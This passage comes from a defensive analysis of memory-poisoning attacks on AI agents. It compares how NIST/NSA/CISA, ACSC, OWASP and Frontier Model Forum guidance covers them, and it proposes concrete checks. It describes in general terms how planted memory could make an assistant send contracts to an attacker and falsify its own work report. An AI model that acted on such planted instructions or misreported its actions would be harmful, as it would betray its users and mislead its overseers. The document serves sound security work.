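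The October practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision, although the agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, a strict list of permitted network addresses, and a monitored gateway for any traffic the agent needs. They also advise operators to map and restrict "persistence mechanisms". Their main examples are channels for copying a model's weights or running the model unmonitored, but a designer can reasonably count long-term memory as a persistence mechanism too.

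The definition of an incident limits their use against memory poisoning. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. Under a footnote, actions that result from prompt injection count as instructed, so prompt injection is not the primary cause of a control incident. If a planted memory led the assistant to send contracts to the archive address, the case would probably fall outside the definition.

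That distinction makes sense for studying models that break rules on their own. It is less useful at the start of an investigation, when the session logs may not show whether the model or its memory caused the problem. An operator who tries to classify the incident before responding could lose evidence, so it is safer to begin the same response in both cases and classify the incident later.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the same exclusion. It also objects that the monitoring practices cover the model, harness, host and network but omit the identities and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts. It proposes using logs from the systems that receive the agent's requests, and verifying the agent's own report of what it did. Mitiga has an interest in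 this argument, but the advice is sound. For example, the office assistant's mail server keeps its own record of each recipient, which would be harder for a hijacked assistant to falsify than a summary of its work.

Recovery needs a similar adjustment. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should preserve the environment as far as an investigation requires and, before restarting an agent, confirm that its monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. All of those could work while the poisoned entry remained in memory, so operators should also check the memory store before restarting.

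ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports further problems identified by participants in a NIST workshop in May: ordinary monitoring may miss prompt injection, and isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use other connected services. For example, shutting down the office assistant's sandbox would leave its access to the mail account intact. Participants therefore wanted containment procedures that cut off the agent's permissions and credentials.

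NIST plans to revise its incident-response guidance after the workshop. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that related work could extend NIST's advice on logs to cover provenance and forensic evidence.

### How well the guidance covers memory attacks

The table compares four texts with the attacks and tasks in earlier sections. "Specific" means a reviewer could check a design against the text without adding a rule. "General" means a broader practice would help, but the designer must work out how to apply it. The first four rows concern preventing a bad write, so merely logging one does not count.

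The OWASP column covers OWASP's article, not the ASI06 entry. The last column covers the technical controls in the October practices, except in the recovery row, where it covers their advice on restarting agents.

| Attack or task | ASD's ACSC and partners | OWASP article | Frontier Model Forum | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write by explicit instruction | General: validate inputs, filter injections | General: scrutinise stored context | General: classifiers for injections | General: restrict persistence |
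| Write under a standing policy | General: validate inputs | General: scrutinise stored context | General: mark external text | General: restrict persistence |
| Write by compaction | Absent | General: do not trust summaries by default | Absent | General: restrict persistence |
| Finished task saved as a procedure | Absent | General: scrutinise stored context | Absent | General: restrict persistence |
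| Promotion between layers | General: clear instruction hierarchy | Specific: take user memories out of the system prompt | General: trained hierarchy | Absent |
| Laundering | General: source checks in logs | General: do not trust summaries by default | Specific within one task: CaMeL | Absent |
| Memory shared among agents | General: segment agents, control handoffs | Absent | Absent | General: limit communication between agents |
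| Cross-session testing | General: red teaming under varied conditions | Absent | General: adversarial testing | General: red-team the controls |
| Recovery | General: rollback and response plans | Absent | General: audit logs | General: check containment before restart |

Only two of the 36 cells contain a specific control, and both controls are narrow. The OWASP control is the change Anthropic made after MemoryTrap. The Forum control is CaMeL, which covers a single agent's task and would need labels that persist between sessions to protect a memory file.

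The joint guidance misses compaction and saved procedures because the agencies recommend controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, and these two channels move text that is already inside it. A filter on incoming mail may pass the stranger's remark on Monday because the remark looks harmless at that point. The assistant can then store it in memory without another check.

### Why the gaps remain

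This is partly because research on attacks is ahead of research on defences. AgentPoison dates from 2024 and MINJA from 2025, so the agencies could have known that memory was a target. Louck's defence and Karunanidhi's test of ranking by provenance appeared only after the joint guidance, so the agencies had good reason not to recommend a particular method of labelling memory.

Immature research explains only some of the gaps in the guidance. The agencies could have briefly recommended keeping dated copies of the memory store and testing an agent in a second session, since neither requires new techniques.

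Another cause is that the agencies wanted advice for many kinds of system. They treat AI security as part of ordinary cyber security because AI systems also run on software, hardware and networks, and this lets an organisation use its existing staff and procedures. But ordinary access control records which account changed a file. In a memory attack, that account belongs to the assistant, which is allowed to write to its memory, so the record looks normal even though an attacker supplied the text.

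There are also no agreed tests for a rule to use. The Forum says that many agent security problems lack standard benchmarks. The six agencies say that small changes in wording can change the results of current evaluations and that these evaluations only partly capture real use, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reports that NIST concluded from its own experiments with agent hijacking that evaluations must keep adapting to weaknesses nobody has yet found. The research papers also define retrieval success in different ways, so a rule that set a maximum rate would first need a definition of what the rate measures.

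The agencies say that existing frameworks may not fully capture attacks unique to agents. They name ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language models, which they say concentrate on weaknesses in the models. This understates what was available, because OWASP's separate list for agents already had an entry on memory, and ATLAS has one too. The agencies include OWASP's agent list among their own resources. Designers can learn from both catalogues that the attack exists, but they still need to work out how to prevent it.

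### General advice or detailed rules

General guidance remains useful when products change, while a rule written around one harness's memory files might not fit another harness that stores session records automatically. A detailed rule can also require the wrong thing. If a regulator had required every memory write to pass a prompt-injection detector, a company could have complied and still been exposed to weak-signal attacks.

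A general method can also lead to a specific control that the guidance doesn't include. The six agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which an analyst identifies actions that could cause harm and the conditions that would lead to them. For example, the office assistant could send a contract to the wrong recipient if the recipient came from memory and nothing checked who had supplied it. The analysis would lead the designer to the recipient check even though every component in the attack worked as intended.

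General advice is hard to audit. Two suppliers can both claim a clear instruction hierarchy, source checks and rollback, even if only one keeps strangers' text out of the system prompt. A small company that buys an assistant probably can't perform its own STPA, so it needs a rule precise enough to put in a contract. NVIDIA's published sandbox controls are that precise, at least for the execution boundary.

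Better rules for memory would specify a result and leave the method open. For example, a rule could say that text from an untrusted source must not supply the recipient of a message in any later session unless the user approves that recipient. A supplier could meet this rule by using labels, using separate variables, or keeping no memory, and a tester could check it without knowing which method was used. Testing would still require agreement on what counts as untrusted and how many attacks to try, but the rule would not become obsolete when the memory system changed.

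Until someone publishes rules like this, the designer can turn the general advice into checks on the office assistant.

| Published advice | Check on the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Clear instruction hierarchy | Capture the prompt at the start of a session. No text derived from outside content has system, developer or user rank |
| Source checks in logs | Pick a stored fact and trace it to the original email using only the harness's records |
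| No write access to logs | Have the assistant's tools and scripts try to change the log and the provenance records. Every attempt fails |
| Restrict persistence mechanisms | List every file, setting and scheduled task that survives a session, with everyone whose text can reach it |
| Red teaming | Plant text in one session and score the assistant's actions in later ones |
| Rollback | Restore an earlier memory in a test copy. The planted text is gone, and the user's older preferences remain |

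HERMES, as Dash and colleagues tested it, would fail the first check.
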